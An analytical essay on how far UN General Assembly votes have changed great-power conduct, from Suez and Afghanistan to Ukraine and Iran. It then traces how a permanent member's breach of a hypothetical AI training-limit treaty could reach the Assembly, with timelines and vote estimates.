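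The comparison between Suez and Hungary isn't perfect. Moscow feared that losing Hungary would weaken its control over the rest of Eastern Europe, so it may have been willing to sacrifice more for Hungary than Britain was for the canal. The Assembly was also less united on Hungary. Most of the 15 states that abstained were Asian or Arab, and many of them were more concerned about Egypt. Still, a few more votes would hardly have persuaded the Soviet Union to leave.

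### Afghanistan

The Soviet Union sent its army into Afghanistan in late December 1979 and vetoed a draft Security Council resolution on 7 January 1980. Two days later, the Council referred the case to the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolution "strongly deplores" the intervention and calls for the withdrawal of "the foreign troops", but does not name the Soviet Union. That omission probably made it easier for some non-aligned governments to vote yes.

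The Assembly repeated its demand every year until 1987 that foreign troops leave Afghanistan. Votes in favor rose from 104 to 123, but about 100,000 Soviet troops remained there for most of the war. The Soviet Union agreed to a withdrawal timetable in April 1988, and its last troops left in February 1989, more than nine years after the Assembly's first vote.

Other pressures explain the withdrawal better. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and China supplied Afghan rebels with weapons and money. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to end a war that was costly and damaged relations with the West. In November 1986 he told his colleagues that the troops should leave within two years. American economic pressure mattered less, since President Reagan lifted the 1980 grain embargo after little more than a year.

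The Assembly helped with the diplomacy over Afghanistan. In November 1980 it backed the Secretary-General's efforts to find a settlement, and from 1982 the UN mediator Diego Cordovez ran indirect talks between Afghanistan and Pakistan that led to the 1988 agreement. The Assembly's yearly votes may plausibly have kept the Soviet Union from treating the occupation as settled, but there is little evidence that they made the Soviet Union withdraw sooner.

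### Grenada

The United States and several Caribbean allies invaded Grenada on 25 October 1983, six days after members of the island's ruling party killed the prime minister, Maurice Bishop. On 28 October the United States vetoed a Security Council draft resolution that 11 members supported. The Assembly adopted a similar text five days later. It called the invasion a "flagrant violation of international law" and asked for foreign troops to leave and free elections to follow. Britain, whose queen was also Grenada's head of state, abstained.

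President Reagan told reporters that the Assembly's vote on Grenada "didn't upset my breakfast at all". American combat troops left by mid-December because they had removed the military government. Grenada held elections a year later, which the Reagan administration wanted anyway. The United States arguably did most of what the Assembly asked, but for its own reasons. No government with influence over the United States tried to make it leave sooner.

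Grenada shows why a withdrawal date alone is poor evidence that a resolution worked. American combat troops left about six weeks after the Assembly's vote, and British and French troops had taken slightly longer to leave Egypt. But the United States had achieved its aims, whereas Britain and France abandoned theirs. The same problem arises with the American invasion of Panama in December 1989, which the Assembly deplored by 75 votes to 20, with 40 abstentions. The troops sent for the invasion went home within weeks, after capturing Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega.

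### The votes on Ukraine

After Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Council referred the case to the Assembly by 11 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. On 2 March the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw completely. Only Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria voted no with Russia, while China and India abstained.

Support peaked in October 2022, when 143 states rejected Russia's claim to have annexed four Ukrainian regions. Two other resolutions that year, one suspending Russia from the Human Rights Council and one calling for a register of war damage, each received fewer than 95 votes in favor. Many governments were willing to defend the principle that borders should not change by force, but not to support a penalty or a demand for payment.

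In February 2025 the United States, which had previously sided with Ukraine, joined Russia, Israel and Hungary in voting against a Ukrainian-backed text in the Assembly. It also proposed a short text of its own, "The path to peace". According to the United Nations, the United States under President Trump had already begun peace talks with Russia without Ukraine or other European states. The Ukrainian-backed text still passed, but with 48 fewer yes votes than a similar one two years earlier.

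The American change of position does not explain the whole decline. In July 2024, when the United States still supported Ukraine in the Assembly, a resolution on the safety of the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant received only 99 yes votes. The comparison is rough because that resolution dealt with a different subject, but it suggests that support had already weakened. UN Geneva (2025) reported that South Africa abstained in 2025 because it thought the Ukrainian text was not inclusive enough and did too little to encourage negotiations.

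The Assembly then adopted European amendments to the American draft by 60 votes to 18, with 81 abstentions. The United States voted against the amendments and abstained on its own amended draft, which passed by 93 votes to 8.

The Council voted on the American text the same day, with a very different result. According to the United Nations (2025), 9 members voted to add a reference to Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity, and 11 voted to add a call for a just peace in line with the Charter. Russia vetoed both additions. The Council then adopted the original text by 10 votes to none, with the United Kingdom and the four European Union members abstaining. The Assembly could criticise Russia more clearly because Russia had no veto there.

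By February 2026 the United States had moved from voting no to abstaining, and 107 states supported Ukraine's latest text. Ukrainian diplomats had been aiming for just over 90, a Ukrainian official told RBC-Ukraine (2026). Support had partly recovered, but the new resolution's demands were also weaker. The 2025 text mainly demanded that Russia withdraw immediately, while the 2026 text called for a ceasefire and the release of prisoners, though it also reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity.

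The United States objected even to parts of this resolution. It asked for a separate vote on the paragraphs about territorial integrity and international law, according to Arab News' *US abstains in UN vote voicing support for Ukraine* (2026). A separate vote could have let states remove those paragraphs without rejecting the whole resolution. The request failed by 69 votes to 11, with 62 abstentions. Ukrainska Pravda's *US abstains from vote on UN resolution supporting lasting peace in Ukraine* (2026) instead describes it as an attempt to amend the text.

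Some governments abstained because they did not want to disturb the peace talks. The American delegate welcomed the call for a ceasefire but said that parts of the text might distract from negotiations, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Marks ‘Grim’ Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine* (2026). Bahrain gave a similar reason on behalf of the Gulf states, which had helped arrange exchanges of more than 4,000 prisoners of war. Its explanation suggests that the Gulf states wanted to remain useful as mediators, and their abstentions do not show that they had come to accept the invasion.

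Russia did not withdraw after any of these votes. Its troops left the area around Kyiv in the spring of 2022 because their attack had failed, and four years after the first resolution they were still fighting in the east and south. The Assembly had more success in asking states not to recognise the annexations, and almost none have recognised them. Most governments would probably have withheld recognition anyway, and doing so required very little of them.

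### Many more states condemned Russia than sanctioned it

In March 2022 Russia published a list of "unfriendly" states that had imposed or joined sanctions or taken other hostile steps against it. The list included 47 UN members, among them Ukraine, all European Union members, the United States, Japan and Singapore. All 47 had voted for the resolution of 2 March. If the list is a fair guide, about a third of the 141 states that condemned the invasion also took economic action.

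The Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw but did not recommend sanctions, so the other two-thirds could support the resolution and keep trading with Russia without contradicting it. Brazil and Turkey both did so, and Turkey's trade with Russia roughly doubled in 2022. In 1951, by contrast, the Assembly had asked for the embargo on China.

A recommendation might not have closed much of the gap over Ukraine, because many of the 141 states depended on Russian grain, fertiliser, fuel or weapons, or objected to Western sanctions in general. A draft that asked for an embargo would probably have lost some of their votes. The sponsors chose a broad condemnation over a more demanding text with less support.

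The early sanctions also cannot have resulted from the Assembly's vote. The United States, the European Union and Britain announced their first measures before the vote on 2 March, including limits on Russia's access to the SWIFT payments network and to its foreign reserves. The governments most determined to punish Russia were already acting, and they were also among the resolution's main supporters.

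The coalition produced more than half of the world's output, a larger share than its number of states would suggest, but it could not isolate Russia. China and India, which had both abstained, bought much of the oil that European countries stopped buying. As with South Africa, trade restrictions had limited effect without the participation of the main trading partners.

### The strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began large-scale air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader. As of early December 2026, the Assembly is not known to have adopted a resolution condemning the strikes or asking the two countries to stop them.

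DAWN's *Emergency Special Session on the US-Israeli War Against Iran* (2026), an open letter dated 2 March, asked governments to request an emergency special session of the General Assembly and declare the attack a war of aggression. It argued that Iran had not attacked the United States or Israel and that talks mediated by Oman had been making progress the day before. The Ugandan newspaper New Vision (2026) reported that a council of former Assembly presidents had also asked the sitting president to consider convening a session. Neither the Security Council nor a majority of UN members requested one.

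The Council had given little sign that such a majority existed. At its emergency meeting on 28 February, most members stopped short of explicitly condemning the United States and Israel, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). Iran then fired missiles and drones at several Arab neighbours. On 11 March the Council adopted a resolution with 135 sponsors that demanded Iran stop these attacks but did not mention the American and Israeli strikes (Middle East Eye, 2026). Members rejected a Russian draft that called on all sides to de-escalate.

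DAWN expected the United States to block any criticism of its own conduct, but the Russian draft had too little support to pass, so the United States did not need to veto it. Without a veto, it was doubtful whether Uniting for Peace applied, but the Assembly could still have adopted a resolution in its regular session, as it did over Grenada.

The 2022 veto initiative required the Assembly to debate the Chinese and Russian vetoes over the Strait of Hormuz and sanctions on Iran, but not the strikes themselves, because the United States had cast no veto. In the April debate, the American ambassador accused the vetoing states of shielding "the world's leading state sponsor of terrorism", according to the United Nations' *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO*. Global Issues reported that in October China's delegate blamed the sanctions dispute partly on American strikes during negotiations.

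Iran's attacks on its neighbours were probably the main reason there was no resolution. In 1983 governments could condemn the invasion of Grenada without defending a government that was bombing other countries. In 2026 many of the states that might have criticised the United States had just sponsored a resolution against Iran, and Gulf governments wanted support for their own security. Some states may also have feared American retaliation, but there is little public evidence of how much this mattered.

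As with Iran, Gaston notes, the Assembly did not take up the American military intervention in Venezuela, in which US forces seized the country's president. She calls the Assembly's failure to adopt a resolution after the Hormuz veto a possible missed opportunity, since the Assembly has often called for ceasefires, appointed mediators or asked the Secretary-General to help.

Diplomacy went ahead elsewhere, and in June the United States and Iran agreed through mediators on a memorandum to cease hostilities and reopen the strait. The Assembly's president welcomed the agreement (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly president welcomes announcement of U.S.-Iran deal*, 2026), but the wider conflict was still going on in early December. In November Israel and the United States abstained on a UN resolution condemning human rights abuses by Iran, citing language they considered problematic (Goldberg, *Israel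 and US abstain from UN resolution condemning Iranian regime*, 2026). That resolution concerned Iran's treatment of its own people and was not an Assembly response to the war.

### Whether votes change what states do

*Sticks and Stones*, a quantitative study by Emilie Hafner-Burton (2008), compared public criticism by the UN's human rights commission, Amnesty International and the news media with governments' later human rights abuses in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Governments often reduced some abuses after being criticised, but continued or increased others.

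In *The Cost of Shame*, James Lebovic and Erik Voeten (2009) found that after the same UN commission condemned a country, lending commitments by the World Bank and other multilateral lenders fell substantially, while total aid from individual governments did not. They suggest that the condemnation gave lenders political cover to lend less. As at Suez, the pressure came from those who controlled money the target needed.

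Neither study measures whether Assembly resolutions end wars, and both mostly cover states weaker than the permanent members. Great powers need less aid and can retaliate against critics, so any effect on them would probably be smaller.

A statistical test of Assembly votes against permanent members would be very difficult because only a handful of cases have occurred over 70 years, and they differ in almost every important respect. The Assembly also tends to act when a crisis is severe and many governments are already applying pressure. If the target then retreats, the resolution may get credit for a retreat that sanctions, military losses or a currency crisis would have caused without it.

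The selection of cases can also make the Assembly look weaker than it is. Cases usually reach it only after a permanent member has refused to compromise in the Council, so they are among the hardest to influence. A government that dropped a plan because it feared condemnation would not appear in the record.

The order of events makes it unlikely that the Assembly's votes were decisive by themselves, though they may have had a small effect. At Suez, the landings came after the first vote, and Britain firmly promised to leave after the United States withheld financial help. Over Afghanistan, the Assembly's demand stayed nearly the same for years while the costs of the war and the Soviet leadership changed. Over Ukraine, the number of yes votes rose to 143 and later fell to 91 without any visible change in Russia's war aims.

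## How an AI breach would reach the Assembly

As of early December 2026, no international agreement on AI has enforcement powers. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is a convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. It exempts national defence and relies on reports and meetings of the parties, with no inspections or penalties. The United States and China have discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, but it was still only a possibility in September 2026 (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*).

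Older arms control treaties, draft AI agreements and the UN's ordinary rules are the best guides to how a breach might reach the Assembly. A treaty could require someone to report breaches to the Assembly, any UN member could complain, a Security Council veto could lead to an Assembly debate, or states could call an emergency special session.

### Treaties that already name the Assembly

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Under Article XII.C of its Statute, the agency's board must report non-compliance "to the Security Council and General Assembly of the United Nations". But the Statute gives the Council a larger role than the Assembly. It calls the Council "the organ bearing the main responsibility" for peace and security and requires the agency to notify it of questions within the Council's competence,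 while the Assembly mainly gets an annual report.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause. Under Article XII(4), the Conference of the States Parties, in which every party has one vote, must bring an issue to the attention of the General Assembly and the Security Council "in cases of particular gravity". If a case is also urgent, the convention's 41-member Executive Council can bring it to them directly under Article VIII. Both the Conference and the Executive Council can decide by a two-thirds majority, and no state has a veto. A permanent member of the Security Council can also lose its seat on the Executive Council, as Russia did in an election in November 2023.

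The chemical weapons clause is the better model for a case against a permanent member. The five permanent members are recognised nuclear powers, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites they offer, so its board has never reported one of them. But all five have accepted the same ban on chemical weapons, and the same inspections, as the other parties. An AI agreement would also have to apply the same rules to permanent members, because the United States and China would be its most important parties. However, the Conference is not known to have sent the Assembly a case against a permanent member, even after Britain accused Russia of a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

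### What the Assembly has done with such reports

The Assembly has usually left nuclear cases to the Council. Its strongest response was probably to North Korea, which the IAEA's board reported in April 1993. In May the Council asked North Korea to cooperate, and in November the Assembly urged it to do so by 140 votes to 1, with 9 abstentions. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

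More often the Assembly has mentioned a case in its yearly resolution on the agency's work. Its 1997 resolution, for instance, took note of reports on Iraq. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council, not the Assembly, imposed sanctions that December. When the board reported Syria in 2011, Russia and China opposed any action by the Council, and the Assembly did not take up the case.

The IAEA board reported Iran again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The board asked the agency's head to send the Security Council and the General Assembly the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Eight days later, China and Russia vetoed a draft Council resolution on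 the Iran sanctions experts. The Assembly debated that veto, but it is not known to have adopted a resolution in response to the board's report.

The Assembly has been more outspoken on chemical weapons. Its yearly resolutions on the Chemical Weapons Convention have condemned attacks that investigators attributed to Syrian forces. The main penalty came from the convention's members, who voted in April 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights in the Conference of the States Parties, by 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions.

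This record suggests a reporting clause would bring an AI breach before all 193 members but would not make them vote on it. The inspectors' findings might be more useful than the referral. Few governments could judge for themselves what a rival had trained, and a finding from a technical body would be harder to dismiss than an accusation from another government.

### A veto inside the AI agreement

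The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would let either of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, block a case before it went beyond the treaty's own bodies. These two states would be the only initial members of the treaty's Executive Council. All "proactive" decisions would need consensus, and each member could also veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. Other states could join the council later, each with the same veto.

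If a smaller party suspected that the United States was hiding a training run, it would first notify the United States, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The party could then request a short-notice inspection, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States could block it.

The council would also have to find a violation before it could demand that the United States give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures. Such a finding would almost certainly count as "proactive", though the draft does not define the term. The decision rules do not require an accused member to abstain, so they protect it even more than the UN Charter does, which requires abstention in some votes on peaceful settlement.

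The drafters rely more on the United States and China watching each other than on council votes. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present to approve any training run above 10²² computing operations, and the technical body would give both governments everything it learned. Other parties would have no such guarantee, so a third state might suspect a breach but lack the evidence to persuade the Assembly.

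The draft gives the UN very little to do. The commentary suggests sending the Executive Council's recommendations to both the General Assembly and the Security Council, an idea borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. This would not help if the United States or China blocked a recommendation, because there would be nothing to send.

The commentary is also slightly wrong about its model when it says that Article XII of the chemical convention gives these powers to the Executive Council. They belong to the Conference, which matters because the AI draft has no equivalent body in which all parties vote.

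One clause might make some evidence public, because it lets the head of the technical body share detailed information with the public if this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. However, the clause is in an article about testing models that states have declared, and either the United States or China could veto publication.

The companion draft to *If Anyone Builds It* avoids most of this problem. Its Executive Council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members. Each would have one vote, and none would have a veto. If all 15 voted, eight votes would be enough to send inspectors to a permanent member. A conference of all parties would consider compliance matters that the Executive Council reported to it.

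The United States and China may well refuse to join a treaty under which other states could outvote them. The great powers took the same position at San Francisco in 1945. Scher and colleagues think no AI agreement would be viable without both countries. A possible compromise would keep the veto over penalties but require the technical body to send its evidence to every party and to the Assembly after a fixed number of days. The accused state could dispute the evidence but could not stop its release.

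### Complaints, veto debates and emergency sessions

Article 35 of the Charter allows any UN member to bring a situation that might endanger peace to the Assembly. The member does not have to be a party to the AI agreement or show that the breach harmed it. It would write to the Secretary-General to request an agenda item. The General Committee, made up of the Assembly's president, its 21 vice-presidents and the chairs of its six main committees, would recommend whether to include the item, and the Assembly would decide by a simple majority.

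No state has a veto over the Assembly's agenda, but a powerful one can keep an item off it. From 1993, Taiwan's allies asked almost every year for an item on Taiwan's participation in the UN, and China and its supporters repeatedly blocked it. A complaint about an AI breach would probably be easier to raise, because the Assembly already discusses military AI under its disarmament items and civilian AI under its development items. A government could speak under either without asking for a new item.

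A veto debate requires more preparation. The 2022 veto initiative covers only vetoes in the Security Council, so an American or Chinese veto inside the AI agreement would not trigger it. States would have to bring a draft resolution on the breach to the Security Council and find nine votes for it. If a permanent member then vetoed the draft, the Assembly would have to meet within 10 working days.

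The same veto could lead to an emergency special session if nine Council members or 97 UN members requested one. Since a training run involves no attack, the members requesting the session would have to argue under Resolution 377 that the run appeared to be a threat to the peace.

### Whether a forbidden training run threatens the peace

The Council has applied the term "threat to the peace" to much more than war. In 1992 its members declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security, and in 2014 the Council said the same of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. An AI system that could help design biological weapons or escape its developers' control could fit this broad meaning. The Council heard warnings of roughly this kind when AI executives briefed it in September 2026, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow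 more powerful* (2026).

It is harder to argue that every breach of a training limit threatens the peace. By Scher and colleagues' figures, training two publicly available models, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and the American gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times as much computing, respectively, as their draft would allow. Neither release led states to call an emergency session. The drafters deliberately set the limit low because better algorithms will get more capability from the same amount of computing, but a low limit also means that a state could break the rule without creating anything obviously dangerous.

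The argument would be stronger if the run were far above the limit, if the state had hidden it from inspectors, or if tests showed that the model had dangerous abilities. If a rival government responded by preparing to attack the data centre, the confrontation could threaten the peace even if the model turned out to be harmless.

States on the Council sometimes avoid saying whether a situation is a threat to the peace. When the Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, it cited the proliferation risks of the nuclear programme and acted under Article 41, but did not expressly call the programme a threat to the peace. An AI agreement could declare in advance that any serious breach is a threat to the peace, but the declaration would not bind the Council or the Assembly.

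Articles 10 and 14 of the Charter allow the Assembly to debate the breach without finding a threat to the peace. Sponsors who could not win agreement on the word "threat" could describe the breach as a treaty violation or a danger to the general welfare and raise it in the regular session. They would give up the speed and symbolism of an emergency session but very little legal power.

### The Council's meetings on AI

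The Council first met on AI in July 2023 and has returned to the subject several times, but it is not known to have adopted a resolution on it. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia issued a statement on AI and international security with Denmark, France and Greece, speaking as individual Council members rather than for the Council. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, says the careful wording reflects disagreement among UN members about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

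That disagreement was plain on 23 September 2026, when France convened a high-level meeting. The speakers included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Bengio called for governments to license the most advanced systems (Stanciuc 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked states to agree on common tests and on ways to verify what models can do.

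Britain and France were the most receptive of the permanent members. Britain wanted a single set of global safety standards and planned to pursue them when it leads the G20 in 2027. France wanted states to write rules together within the UN and strengthen monitoring. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), Russia's delegate said that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. Under a consensus rule, any participant, including Russia, could block an agreement.

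Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". The Council discussed AI again on 24 November, along with drones and disinformation, and Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call to keep "killer robots" out of the future (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)).

### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

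The Assembly has gone further than the Council by creating two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, though neither can investigate a breach. It adopted their terms of reference without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to a list by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025).

The panel has 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity. They review existing research and write a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. They cannot inspect a data centre or demand a company's records. The dialogue is an annual meeting where governments and others exchange views, and its main product is a summary by its co-chairs. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes the two bodies' purpose as promoting sustainable development and bridging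 digital divides.

Both mandates also exclude military AI, which the Assembly handles separately as a disarmament matter. A frontier training run is hard to classify as civilian or military, because the same model can be used to write software, advise a hospital and plan a cyberattack. A government accused of a breach could call its run military to keep the panel from examining it, or civilian to object to a disarmament debate. The Assembly could close this gap by widening the panel's mandate, and no permanent member could veto the change, but the panel would still need evidence from someone with access to the chips.

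The United States did not force a vote in August 2025, but it did in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel on the impact of AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no (Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026)). China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies voted yes. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to The Republic.

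### How states have voted on AI

The number of delegations that raised AI in the Assembly's general debate rose from five in 2022 to 128 in September 2026 (Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026)).

In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a text on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with Russia and the United States opposed. The full Assembly adopted it in December, along with two other texts on AI and weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

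| Assembly vote | For, against, abstaining | Permanent members voting no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Russia, United States |
| AI in the control of nuclear weapons, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Russia, United States |
| Members of the scientific panel, February 2026 | 117–2–2 | United States |

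The resolution on military AI called for little more than informal talks in Geneva. The nuclear resolution demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and four of the five permanent members voted against it. Support thus fell when a resolution demanded more of the states that own the technology, and a resolution accusing one of those states of a breach would demand even more.

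Later talks on autonomous weapons followed a similar pattern. In autumn 2026, 163 states again supported an Assembly text (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But in November, negotiators agreed to keep talking and left open whether any future rules would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States.

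### The American and Chinese positions

American policy has changed sharply since 2024. In March of that year the United States led the Assembly's first resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. More than 120 other states backed it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote (Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024)). Later that year the United States supported a resolution on military AI. In 2025 it opposed a similar one, warning of "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. On 22 September 2026 President Trump said that while the United States was competing with China, it would reject efforts to control AI.

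China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, reports that China repeated this in its October 2026 "Xiong'an Vision", which also promised developing countries more cooperation on open-source AI. Many of those countries have reason to welcome the offer, since a UN advisory body found that 118 states, most of them in the developing world, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

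China's support for UN discussion of AI does not mean it would accept limits on itself. It abstained on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons and is not known to have offered foreign inspectors access to its data centres. If other states accused it of breaking an AI agreement, it could defend the UN's role in setting rules while denying that the Assembly had the right to judge its conduct.

A committee vote on 25 November 2026 showed how difficult it could be to build a majority on AI governance. A Russian draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI for development passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States said the text favoured certain technologies, and the European Union called it an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks had begun.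 Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

A simple majority was enough for that draft. A recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of those voting yes or no. If the draft had been one, the 57 votes against would have required 114 in favour, and it would have failed by 35 votes.

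## A worked case: a permanent member breaks an AI agreement

The case below is hypothetical, because no permanent member is yet bound by an AI agreement with enforceable limits. The training limit comes from Scher and colleagues, the timetable from real Council and Assembly cases, and the vote counts from states' past votes on AI and on breaches by permanent members.

### What the case assumes

In this case, all five permanent members have joined an AI agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. An inspection agency can report a breach to the Council and the Assembly, and the accused state cannot block the report. This assumption favors the Assembly, since the United States or China could block such a report under Scher and colleagues' draft.

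The violator starts a run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit. It uses 300,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, and each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run therefore lasts 10²⁷ ÷ (300,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds, or about 96 days. It passes the limit in under two and a half hours, so other states cannot realistically prevent the breach and can only try to stop the run before it finishes.

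The agency reports the breach on day 30 of the run. Nine or more Council members support a draft resolution demanding a halt, and the violator vetoes it. The violator is China in one version of the case and the United States in the other.

It is safer to assume a veto if China breaks the agreement than if the United States does. Several Council members are usually American allies, so a draft resolution against the United States might not get the nine votes it needs. It would then fail without a veto, so the 2022 veto initiative would not apply, and it would be doubtful whether Uniting for Peace did.

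### From the report to the vote

| Step | Shortest | Realistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency reports to the Council and the Assembly | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| The Council votes and the violator vetoes | Day 1 | Day 20 |
| The Council refers the case to the Assembly | Day 1 | Day 22 |
| An emergency special session opens | Day 2 | Day 23 |
| The Assembly votes | Day 2 | Day 42 |
| The first governments change their export rules | Day 5 | Day 72 |

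The shortest timetable is legally possible but would need a finished draft resolution and a majority ready to vote for it. The Assembly moved even faster over Hungary in 1956, when the veto, the referral and the vote all happened on the same day. Over Ukraine in 2022, the vote came five days after the veto.

A realistic timeline combines the delays in two slower cases. Bahrain negotiated its Hormuz draft for nearly three weeks before the veto. After the American veto on Palestinian membership in April 2024, the Assembly took 22 days to adopt a resolution. An AI case could easily take longer, because governments would have to judge technical evidence that few of them understand.

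The shortest figure for export rules is three days, the time a new US chip rule took to come into effect after the Commerce Department filed it on 16 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The realistic figure is 30 days, the time the Assembly gave states in 1951 to report on their embargoes.

The longest delay may come before the agency reports anything. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA's board did not report Iran to the Council until 2006. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme until defectors revealed it. A cluster of 300,000 chips would be harder to hide because it would draw roughly 420 megawatts, including cooling. But a government could admit that the cluster existed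 and lie about its use.

### What happens to the run in the meantime

The agency reports on day 30 of the training run. The Assembly would vote on day 32 under the shortest calendar, with 64 days of training left, or on day 72 under the realistic one, with 24 days left. After the realistic vote, governments would change their export rules around day 102, when training had already ended. If the agency had reported later than day 54, the realistic vote would also have come too late.

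A run of 96 days is a reasonable example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer could get a better result by starting later with better chips and algorithms. Its central estimate is that frontier runs will reach that length in 2027.

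A nine-month run would give the Assembly much more time. But a violator that expected trouble could use a million chips and finish the same run in 29 days, before the agency reported it. Developers also save copies of a model as they train it, so a government that obeyed a demand to stop on day 72 would still have a model with three-quarters of its planned training.

Delay does more harm because AI is improving quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report by the testing organisation METR, found that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows by 30 per cent in the 42 days of the realistic calendar, and nearly fourfold in the seven months that the International Court of Justice needed for its Wall opinion.

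Progress may also be speeding up. Another METR report, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times, but METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

These rates describe companies that no treaty restrains. In the hypothetical case, the other parties would have stopped at the limit, so only the violator would progress beyond it. A six-week delay would therefore be more serious than in an open race.

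### Estimating the votes

No vote closely matches this case, so any estimate depends on judgement. The committee vote of 25 November 2026 on a Russian draft about AI governance is a useful starting point because it was recent, concerned a related subject, and divided the membership, with all but 10 members taking part. According to EconoTimes, Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland were among those voting no, while Mexico voted yes and Zambia abstained.

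The table estimates how each group would vote, in a pessimistic and an optimistic case, on a resolution that finds a breach and asks the violator to stop. Each cell gives votes for, votes against and abstentions. The individual numbers are guesses, but they make the assumptions easy to change.

| Position in November 2026 | China, low | China, high | United States, low | United States, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
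| 57 voted no | 50–0–7 | 57–0–0 | 10–17–30 | 35–4–18 |
| 47 abstained | 10–5–32 | 30–2–15 | 20–5–22 | 35–2–10 |
| 79 voted yes | 5–45–29 | 25–20–34 | 50–5–24 | 70–2–7 |
| **Total** | **65–50–68** | **112–22–49** | **80–27–76** | **140–8–35** |
| Yes votes needed for two-thirds | 100 | 44 | 54 | 16 |

The resolution would pass against the United States in both cases, but against China only in the optimistic one.

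The range for the United States fits earlier votes fairly well. About 68 per cent of members condemned the invasion of Grenada and 47 per cent the invasion of Panama. The same shares today would be 132 and 91 states. American allies have also voted against the United States on arms and AI. The Arms Control Association reported that only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in opposing the November 2025 committee text on military AI.

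On 29 October 2026 the disarmament committee passed a text on the illegal trade in small arms by 178 votes to 1, with the United States opposed, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). That count is an upper limit on the support to expect for a resolution against a permanent member that broke an AI agreement, because the small arms text accused no permanent member and had passed without a vote in each of the previous four years.

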